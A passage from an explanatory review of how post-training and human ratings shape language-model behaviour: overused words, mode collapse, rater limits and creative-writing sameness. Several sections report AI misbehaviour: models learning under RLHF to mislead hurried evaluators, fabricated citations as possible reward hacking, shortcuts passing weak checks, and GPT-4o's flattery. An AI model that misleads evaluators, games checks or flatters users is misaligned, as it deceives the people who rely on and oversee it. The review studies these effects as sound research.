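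Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like such words. They had Llama write 30 pairs of abstracts. Both abstracts in a pair were based on the same notes and closely matched in length, but one contained many words typical of Instruct and the other contained few. Developers often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants there, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. After discarding careless responses, they had 4,039 choices. Participants preferred the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

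That preference is very slight, but training can amplify it. By the formula for the optimum, it would multiply the odds of the wordier style by about 2.6 at a $\beta$ of 0.1, and by about 120 at a $\beta$ of 0.02. A preference this slight could therefore, in principle, produce an increase like that of "underscore", which became 29 times as common.

The experiment provides less evidence about "delve" itself, because public backlash against the word led Juzek and Ward to exclude it and 20 other well-known AI words. "Nuanced" had the largest increase of all, but when it appeared in the abstract with more of the favoured words, participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest the word may have stood out and put people off. If so, the raters who shaped earlier models could still have liked it, but the experiment can't show that they did.

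The comparison of the two Llama models has a gap as well, because Instruct had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward set this aside because, they said, nobody had shown that fine-tuning causes overuse of words. There is now at least one example. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to pick a word, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". To find the source, he put the same request about 200 times to each published stage of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model. The base model never gave "serendipity". After supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%, and it then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Two smaller open models never gave it at any stage, so this evidence covers only one word in one model.

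Preference training can also amplify unwanted behaviours. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), DPO amplified all four under study, compared with supervised fine-tuning alone. The researchers tried to prevent this by intervening in training. Their best interventions reduced the behaviours on average, but the reduction was statistically significant for only one of the four.

Some recent attributions of behaviour to RLHF rest on analogy. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines chatbots' habit of writing "not X but Y" and calls RLHF "probably the decisive one" among the habit's sources. It argues that if preference training can make models overuse single words, as Juzek and Ward's earlier work suggests, it can make them overuse a whole construction. The paper acknowledges that this is an inference and that its measurements don't compare models before and after preference training.

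*Not X, but When* (2026) does include such models, for the Mandarin version of the construction. Human writers in its reference texts used the construction 0.94 times per 10,000 characters, while commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times. Ten of the 12 small open models, which were at various stages of training, used it less than 0.5 times. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO therefore don't produce the habit automatically. The cause may lie in the commercial models' data, size or rewards, none of which outsiders can inspect. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Wu, Li and colleagues reviewed the research up to October 2026 and concluded that the mechanism behind overused words remains unsettled.

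### Repetitive answers from a model without RLHF

One well-known attribution of a model's behaviour to RLHF was mistaken, because OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. In November 2022 the researcher Janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, described strange behaviour in OpenAI's text-davinci-002 in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, whose title originally ended with "due to RLHF". When Janus asked whether bugs are real, the model almost always replied that there is no one answer. If Janus changed a sentence partway through, the model often returned to the same ending. Asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the original GPT-3 base model spread its choices fairly evenly.

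OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. According to a comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, it had used FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model answers that raters had marked 7 out of 7. Janus added a correction and apologised. For months Janus had told dozens of people about behaviours "due to RLHF", and nobody had objected, partly because reinforcement learning is known to narrow a model's output and so seemed a plausible cause.

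The correction doesn't rule out human feedback, since raters had chosen which model answers went into the training data. In the same discussion, a commenter reports that Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, told them those answers came mostly from earlier trained models. If OpenAI had trained some of those models with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have copied their habits, much as GPT-5.5 could copy goblins.

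A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated the number test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. On Janus's original prompt the model did not settle on 97, and across four prompts there was no consistent difference in variety between the base model and the others. The post covers only a few prompts, and one commenter objected that text-davinci-003 wrote far more repetitive poetry than its predecessor. The commenter pointed out that a model can vary its next word freely and still end every story the same way. Both observations could be correct, because a test of random numbers doesn't measure variety in poems.

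Open models now let researchers make the stage-by-stage comparison that Janus couldn't. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed two versions of Olmo 3 7B through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. It measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The "Think" version, which learned from the written reasoning of two other models, lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and 4% in DPO. The "Instruct" version, which learned from a broader mix of examples, lost 38% in supervised fine-tuning and another 23% in DPO. A third group of models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept 93% of the variety.

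Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the stage at which variety disappears depends on the training data. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model, but it shows that repetitive output alone isn't enough to identify which method a developer used.

### Checks that separate a traced cause from a guess

The goblin investigation used four checks, each against a different error. Looking for clusters of the behaviour guards against blaming a reward for something that is common everywhere. Auditing the reward shows whether it favours the behaviour, and tracking the behaviour during training shows whether it grows while the reward is in use. Removing the reward tests whether the behaviour would have appeared anyway.

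| Check | Goblins | GPT-4o's flattery | "Delve" and similar words | text-davinci-002's repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering: does the behaviour concentrate where the suspected reward applied? | Yes: 66.7% of mentions came from 2.5% of responses | Partly: it arrived with an update that changed several things | Partly: Instruct uses many such words far more than the base model, but also had other training | No: the model had no RLHF |
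| Reward audit: does the reward favour it? | Yes, in 76.2% of datasets | OpenAI published no audit | Indirect: new raters preferred such words 52.4% of the time, in a test without "delve" | None |
| Change during training: does it grow under the reward? | Yes, with and without the Nerdy prompt | OpenAI published no data | Unknown: Juzek and Ward compared only finished models | None |
| Removal: does it go away without the reward? | Unclear: OpenAI reports no retrained model | Unclear: the rollback reversed every change | Nobody has tested it | The behaviour occurred without RLHF |

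The four checks do not establish who or what supplied the reward. Of the behaviours in the table, the goblins have the best-supported cause but the least clear connection to human judgement, while the reverse is true of GPT-4o's flattery.

Only the developer can supply some facts about its own failure, such as which signals it added, what its tests measured and when its staff raised doubts. OpenAI had little to gain by admitting that it released GPT-4o's update despite its testers' unease, which makes the admission easier to believe. Its claims about causes deserve more caution, because outsiders can't rerun the goblin audit or see how much weight the thumbs signal carried. OpenAI also found the Nerdy reward by searching for one that favoured goblins, and a search through many rewards can turn up a match by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation here because the match agrees with the clustering,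 but OpenAI doesn't say how often its other rewards favoured the same words.

Developers also choose which incidents to explain. Mentions of goblins are easy to count and harmless to admit to, and GPT-4o's flattery was too public to ignore. If a reward made answers slightly more evasive, developers would have no single word to search for, and users might never complain. Two published cases therefore can't show how often rewards create unwanted habits, or how many of those habits began with human raters.

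## Expert work: what raters can and cannot judge

A rating records how good an answer looks to one person in the time they have. The answer that looks best is usually the best on easy questions, but on hard ones the rater may not notice what is wrong. In Sharma and colleagues' study, crowdworkers missed more falsehoods as the misconceptions got harder. The claim that human feedback misses expert quality rests on this gap between how good an answer looks and how good it is, and training might widen the gap.

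Suppose raters simply approve or reject each answer. Let $c$ be the share of the model's answers that are correct, $s$ the chance that a rater approves a correct answer, and $f$ the chance that a rater approves a wrong one. Then

$$\text{approval rate} = c\,s + (1-c)\,f.$$

A model can raise its approval rate by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 65% of its correct answers and 45% of its wrong ones. Raising the share of correct answers by one percentage point adds 0.2 points to overall approval, while raising the approval rate for wrong answers by one point adds 0.5. If both are equally easy to learn, the model gains more approval by becoming more convincing. On harder tasks the approval rates for correct and wrong answers move closer together, and once they are equal, being right more often no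 longer raises approval.

### Training against a hurried judge

Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks with known answers (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem (34 on average). Both models had 7 billion parameters and had already learned their tasks by imitation.

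The researchers then trained the models with PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. People wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set. This crude reward correlated with human verdicts almost as strongly as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.59 versus 0.63).

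Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the answers to the questions, and 10 students with Python experience judged the programs. They had three minutes to assess the argument for an answer or ten to assess a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether the model had produced what they were judging before or after PPO.

| | Questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
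|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved under any of these rewards. In the first column, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. They were still trying, since they used their full three minutes both times and spent slightly longer on the later programs. When the researchers rewarded the true answer instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often.

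Asking more people would not have fixed the ratings, because a majority vote only helps when most raters are right. If every evaluator had the same independent chance of approving any wrong answer, a majority vote of three would have cut approval of wrong answers in the first column from 41% to 37% before PPO, but raised it from 65% to 72% afterwards.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged much of this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report that, in the code, the reward model for the questions did not receive the passage, so it could not tell whether an argument fitted the facts. The model in training received only the opening of each passage, which made 86–88% of the questions unanswerable, according to GPT-4o. Training under these conditions could teach the model little except how to sound right.

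They then gave both models the whole passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Training with the Chatbot Arena reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, most of that gain disappeared, although accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain with the other two rewards.

In a reply that appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the original team argues that popular training software often cuts long texts, and that hiding the passage simulated raters who have no time to check a long source. Hiding the passage is a fair way to represent a rushed rater, but the original paper mentioned neither restriction and presented its training as standard practice.

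The programming result has held up better. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions there too, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The result's weakness is that the reward came from two automatic tests, not from a reward model trained on human ratings. So there is decent evidence that a model trained to pass a weak check also gets past people who check in the same weak way, but much less evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which the reward model is normally given whatever text the question is about. The critics don't doubt that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback.

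Citations are a good place to look for the same effect in released models, because a made-up reference seems real until somebody checks it. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to favour dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models at different stages of training. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not, overall, in the base models. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about which ones existed. It scored the post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

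We would expect this if raters had rewarded the look of scholarship, but a model that was only following the instruction to cite something would behave in much the same way. Naboulsi also predicted, before collecting data, that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, but it did not. The paper concludes "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require changing the reward during training.

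### Whether experts do better

Wen and colleagues' evaluators were competent but short of time. Specialists with more time should catch more, and developers now pay for their judgement. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, experts from each industry compared a model's work with another professional's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best model of the time, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases.

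Even among experts, some of Claude's wins may reflect presentation more than substance, because it did particularly well on aesthetics such as document formatting. The experts may also have recognised which company's model they were reading, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Claude often wrote in the first person.

Experts also disagree with each other, and how much they disagree depends on what they are judging. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians applied the same criterion to the same 50 items and reached a kappa of 0.47. One of them agreed almost perfectly with the paper's author, at 0.88, so a study using only that pair would have made the judgement look easy. In *What Users Cannot See*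 (2026), two experts rated emotional support from AI models. Their agreement was 0.80 on soothing and 0.69 on reframing, but 0.40 on endorsement.

Some of this disagreement comes from how people use a scale. The raters in *ProcessPrefBench* (2026) scored how well answers respected a user's preferences, from 0 to 2, and first reached a kappa of 0.27. After discussing the boundaries between scores, they rescored the same items and reached 0.72. One rater may have deferred to the other, but they had probably already agreed about many of the answers and meant different things by a "1".

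Raters can also struggle to judge expert work because they lack the relevant facts. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tests AI answers to questions about statutes. Two of its researchers graded a set of answers using the official answer and the relevant legal documents. They agreed closely (kappa = 0.88) and said the task needed no specialised legal expertise. In such cases, a lawyer contributes largely by knowing the right answer, which someone can write down once and give to other raters.

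Sometimes experts disagree even when each has the facts and is applying a defensible standard. Akarajaradwong and Nutanong (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave three trained examiners the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam, along with the official grading rules and a model answer. Their agreement was just 0.36 on alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Two examiners read the rules the same way, and the third read them differently.

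More time or better information reduces errors, and discussion can fix an unclear scale. But when examiners read the rules differently, adding more examiners would show only which reading is more popular, not which is right, and a reward model trained on their marks would lean towards the popular one. AI judges already seem to do this. Of 26 models that graded the same Thai answers, 22 scored in or near the range of the two examiners in the majority, and only one came close to the third examiner's. Three leading models agreed with one another at 0.77, but this is weak evidence of reliability because it mostly reflects their shared lean towards the majority's reading.

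A developer can't tell from the ratings alone whether a dissenting expert is mistaken, has a different standard, or has noticed something the others missed. In the last case, averaging the ratings discards the most useful one.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the rating

Experts often know more than they can explain, which philosophers call tacit knowledge. An experienced editor or engineer, for example, may sense that something is wrong before they can say what it is. Preference comparisons suit this kind of knowledge better than most methods because the rater only has to choose, without explaining the choice.

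The comparison still doesn't record the reason for the expert's choice. One lawyer may reject a draft contract because a clause would fail in court, and another because the draft reads badly. Both rejections are recorded the same way, so the reward model has to learn the difference from many other comparisons. Experts are expensive, so there are fewer of those comparisons. If the better contract is usually also the better formatted one, formatting is the easier pattern to learn, much as length was in Singhal and colleagues' experiments.

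Some expert judgments take longer than the few minutes a rating allows. A programmer may find out that a design is bad only after maintaining it for a year, and a scientist may need to run an experiment before judging a hypothesis. A quick rating from either is a guess about the outcome. It may be a good guess, but it reflects little of what they would learn later.

One way round this is to measure the outcome. *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) describes a benchmark for “research taste”, the ability to choose promising problems and experiments. The model designs experiments to find, for example, the best way to fine-tune another model for some task. A model with better taste reaches the same performance with less computing power, so nobody has to define taste or recognise it. This works because the experiments are short and the goal can be measured as a number. It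 would be much harder to build a similar test for a legal strategy or a course of psychotherapy.

### Rubrics written by experts

With a rubric, an expert writes down in advance what a good answer needs, taking time and looking things up if necessary. A cheaper grader then checks each answer against the list. In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for individual medical conversations and a model graded the responses. The high agreement in *Beyond Case Law* suggests that this can work well when the official answer settles most of what matters.

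Raters who share a rubric can still disagree about questions it doesn't address. The Thai examiners disagreed despite having official rules and a model answer. Physicians using HealthBench's criteria also disagreed, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) attempts to separate the sources of their disagreement. Tacit knowledge is also the part of expertise least likely to appear in a rubric. A model trained on the rubric may learn to satisfy every criterion and still produce work that the expert who wrote the rubric would reject.

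### Models that help find faults

Another approach is to give the rater an assistant. In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that wrote critiques of code. It was trained partly on programs into which people had deliberately inserted bugs, so the faults were known. Checking a critique's few specific complaints is usually easier for a rater than searching a whole program for mistakes. The critic found more bugs than paid reviewers did, but it also reported some that weren't there. People working with it produced fewer of these false alarms than it did alone.

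Wen and colleagues point out that most research on such assistants had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones that matter here. In much of the newer work, the model doesn't assist a rater but replaces one, and its record as a judge varies a great deal with the task:

- *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) studied agents doing customer-service tasks. An AI judge passed 39.9% of the attempts that people had marked as failures, while failing only 1.8% of the successes. On whether the agent had followed company policy, none of the four evaluation methods beat a rule that always answers "compliant". People found that question hard as well.
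- In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, an AI judge passed a formal test for standing in for the expert on solutions written by people. It failed on solutions written by AI, which are the only kind it would see in training.
- *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports a better result. A jury of AI models matched the first panel of medical experts more closely than a second human panel did, although the second panel had rescored only 30 cases.
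- In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), an AI judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons of professional work from GDPval.

In the medical study with missing information, all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, and combining their votes didn't correct this. Lenient judges are a particular problem in training because training then rewards the wrong answers they accept.

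Stronger models make better judges of hard material. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a judge called JEV with GPT-6. The two perform nearly equally on ordinary preferences, but on 169 difficult pairs of answers of similar length, JEV picked the right answer 75.1% of the time and GPT-6 94.1%. A developer who tested JEV only on how well it predicts people's preferences would have missed this 19-point gap.

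### Rewards that need no rater

A verifiable reward removes the rater, so a proof that passes a proof checker is rewarded whether or not anyone finds it convincing. Wen and colleagues' control experiment supports this, since the same models that learned to mislead people under a weak reward learned to be more accurate under the true reward. In the customer-service study, the benchmark's built-in scoring also matched people's judgements of task success more closely than the AI judge did.

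An automatic check has to be a good one, though. Wen and colleagues' programming reward was automatic, but it went wrong because two simple tests are a poor measure of whether a program works. Naboulsi cites a 2026 audit by Zhong and colleagues, which found that 16% of 1,968 benchmark tasks with hand-written checks were exploitable. Naboulsi also cites a study by Ren and colleagues of science problems for which models had given the correct final answer. The models had used an invalid shortcut on 2.2% of the easiest problems, 28.3% of harder ones and 37.4% of the hardest. A check on the final answer would have rewarded all of these shortcuts. So even without a human rater, the gap between looking right and being right can grow with difficulty, unless the check also covers the reasoning.

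### Progress where answers are hard to check

If weak human ratings limit what models can do, that limit should be visible by late 2026. There is no sign of it in mathematics. Models trained heavily on checkable tasks now prove major theorems, even though a typical rater could not assess the proofs.

Progress elsewhere is less clear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and see a "growing chasm" between tasks that are easy to verify and those that are not. They cite an experiment in which they had leading AI agents carry out and write up open-ended research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers.

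METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has found that the abilities AI research depends on are advancing quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When every design is useless, raters have little to work with, because even the best one is bad.

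Todd argues that when AI models are worse at some tasks, people wrongly conclude that they aren't improving quickly at them. In one benchmark, models score more than a thousand conceptual arguments, and researchers compare those scores with experts' scores. If the trend since 2023 continues, Todd expects models to match experts on this benchmark in the first half of 2028. On a demanding legal benchmark, GPT-5.4 could not complete any of the tasks in March 2026, but GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

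These positions are closer than they sound, because performance can improve on both checkable and open-ended tasks while the gap between them widens. If success rose from 40% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 10% to 30% on open-ended ones, the gap would double even though open-ended success had tripled. Kapoor and colleagues would be right about the gap, and Todd would be right about the progress. Their main disagreement is whether performance on open-ended tasks is a couple of years behind, as Todd thinks, or is held back by obstacles that more of the same training won't remove.

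Benchmarks may not settle whether models match experts. The benchmark for conceptual arguments measures agreement with experts, so a model could score as well as they do by repeating their shared mistakes. Models may also do worse in real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that benchmark trends predict models can handle with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the predicted lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because the tasks differ, but they would have to be more than 30 times too high for there to be no gap.

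Even a large gap wouldn't prove that human raters are the cause, because open-ended tasks also tend to be longer and to have results that arrive late and depend on facts nobody gave the model. To separate these explanations, researchers could train three copies of one model on the same open-ended task, one using ratings from hurried crowdworkers, one using ratings from specialists with plenty of time, and one using measured outcomes. If the copies performed equally well, the quality of the ratings would not be what holds models back.

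## Creative writing: lost variety and the judgement of professional writers

Fiction and poetry can't be checked mechanically the way a proof can, and two good stories written from the same prompt may have almost nothing in common. Critics of AI models' creative writing complain that the outputs are too much alike and that even the best fall short of what skilled writers value. These two complaints need separate evidence, because a model could have either fault without the other.

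### What post-training does to variety

In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) had Meta's Llama 2 base model and its chat version invent customers, one at a time, who each reviewed a coffee machine. The base model's customers had a wide range of nationalities and covered all 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. The chat model's customers were American, Chinese or occasionally Mexican, and covered six types. The sentiment of the base model's reviews ranged from −0.75 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while almost all of the chat model's reviews scored close to 1.

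The chat model also varied little in how it stated facts. When Mohammadi gave it the words "Grace Hopper was", its accounts of the computer scientist fell into four clusters, while the base model's were spread out. He then took one of the chat model's openings and added "She was not". The model wrote that she was not 9 but 114 years old when she died, then immediately returned to its usual summary of her career.

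Mohammadi blames RLHF, but the chat model had also been through supervised fine-tuning. The developers of Tülu 3 published the model after each training stage, which allows a finer comparison. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had it play games in which a predictable player loses. In hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place, and an opponent program with access to the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, measured how much the same models' poems differed in meaning. The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter version. The game scores are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

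| Stage | Variety of poems | Hide-and-seek | Rock paper scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% | 51.0 | −15.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8% | 6.2 | −21.3 |
| After DPO | 10.8% | −30.2 | −34.0 |

Perfectly random play would score about 71 in hide-and-seek and 0 in rock paper scissors. Both training stages, imitation and DPO, made the model more predictable. Imitation caused most of the loss of variety in the poems, but DPO caused more of it in rock paper scissors. This agrees with what Karouzos and colleagues found in Olmo 3, where the training data determined which stage reduced variety the most.

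Supervised fine-tuning need not reduce variety. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), a model can start out less or more varied than the text developers want it to match, and fine-tuning can bring it closer to that text in both cases. The choice of examples can also create a cliché, even if no rater prefers it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's habit of writing about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

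### Do all models write the same thing?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether models from different companies give similar answers. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, selected 100 and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They scored pairs of answers for similarity in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. Answers to different requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average score was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to the same request from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about wealth and self-help.

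Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to one request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They scored pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some convergence is real, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

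In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and most answers involved a river. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and a river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may only be reproducing a human habit. Testing this requires human answers to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but left them out because they suspected that most had come from AI.

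*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compares stories from 10 models, including leading commercial ones, with stories written by people, and finds the models' stories consistently more alike. Different companies' models may also be converging. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) examines three years of models on a test that asks for original uses of objects. The average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On requests from Jiang and colleagues' collection, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

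None of this shows that human feedback caused the convergence. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may share data sources or train on text that other models wrote, but leave the cause open.

### The case for blaming raters' taste for the familiar

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the loss to the raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this tendency, they will favour a typical answer over an unusual one that is just as good, and an accurate reward model will learn to do the same. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and write the reward as

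$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x),$$

leaving out a noise term. Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is its probability under the base model, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. The weight $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, with the base model as the starting point, gives

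$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them. Training then raises their original probabilities to the power $\gamma$, which is above 1 whenever raters favour typical answers.

Suppose a base model tells four jokes that people consider equally good, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Raising these to the power of 4 gives 0.0256, 0.0081, 0.0016 and 0.0001. Dividing each by their total gives new probabilities of about 72%, 23%, 5% and 0.3%. The fourth joke now comes up about once in 350 tries instead of once in ten.

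To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated answers. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but raters tended to rate the more typical one as more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 and 0.65 using those from another base model.

This is good evidence that raters lean towards typical text, but it doesn't prove that this preference is a mistake. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the more typical one may be easier to follow. The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to a weight of 0.0057 on the total. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, that would give a power of about 1.3, well below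 the 4 in the example.

Even a strong bias does little harm under a strong penalty. With $\alpha$ at 0.57 and $\beta$ at 1, the four jokes would end up at about 48%, 31%, 16% and 5%. The raters' taste and the weak penalty therefore produce the collapse together. The theory also does not explain the variety that Tülu lost in supervised fine-tuning, which was about 70% of the total loss in Zhang and colleagues' own test on poems.

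### Getting variety back

A different prompt can recover much of the lost variety. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks the model for several answers at once, each with a probability. When they asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", all three attempts opened with a woman called Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the same prompt led to an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

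When Tülu wrote poems after DPO, verbalized sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's variety, compared with 23.8% for a direct request. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes 1.83 after direct requests and 3.01 after verbalized sampling. Most of that gain came from asking for several jokes at once, since a plain list without probabilities scored 2.93. The probabilities mattered more for poems, where direct requests scored 1.90, plain lists 2.07 and verbalized sampling 2.39.

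These results fit with *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), which traces the sampling failure to post-training. A tuned model may be able to describe how often each answer should appear and still give the same one every time.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried simpler rewordings of the prompt on the more recent models they tested, such as asking for a metaphor that avoids clichés. The answers became more varied by most measures, and the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could have been due to chance, so some of the extra variety may be in the wording rather than the ideas.

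Prompting for variety leaves the work to the user or product designer. Changing the training is harder, because a standard reward scores one answer at a time, and variety is a property of a set of answers. Mohammadi makes the same point about raters, whose preference between two answers may depend on what else the model tends to write. A rater who sees only one of a model's many lighthouse stories may enjoy it, and has no way to penalise the repetition.

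One remedy, used by Xiao and colleagues, is to make the reward depend on the model's whole spread of answers. At the method's optimum, a model would tell each of four jokes that raters liked equally 25% of the time, however often the starting model told each one. Chung and colleagues (2025) modified post-training to make creative writing more diverse. Zhang and colleagues object that such training methods, including Chung and colleagues', tend to be expensive or to work only on open models.

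### When people write with a model

Sameness could matter less if writers used a model's suggestions in their own ways. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested this by having people write essays either alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, then measuring how much the essays' key points overlapped in wording.

| Writers | Average overlap between essays |
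|---|---|
| Alone | 0.1536 |
| With GPT-3 | 0.1578 |
| With InstructGPT | 0.1660 |

The essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those of either other group, while GPT-3 made no significant difference. Both models contributed similar amounts of text, so the effect does not come simply from accepting more help. Similarity was about 8% higher than among essays written alone, which a reader of two essays would probably not notice but which would matter more across thousands. The comparison can't separate the effect of training on ratings from that of training on example answers.

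### Where trained writers and other readers part

A varied model might still write badly, and readers differ on what good writing is. West and Potts had online raters compare four-line poems on four topics from the Llama 3.1 base model and two tuned versions. In separate comparisons, raters judged which poem was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred. The base model produced the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant. Preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). The test was small, with only five poems per model on each topic, but it suggests that ordinary ratings would teach a model to write pleasant poems more than original ones.

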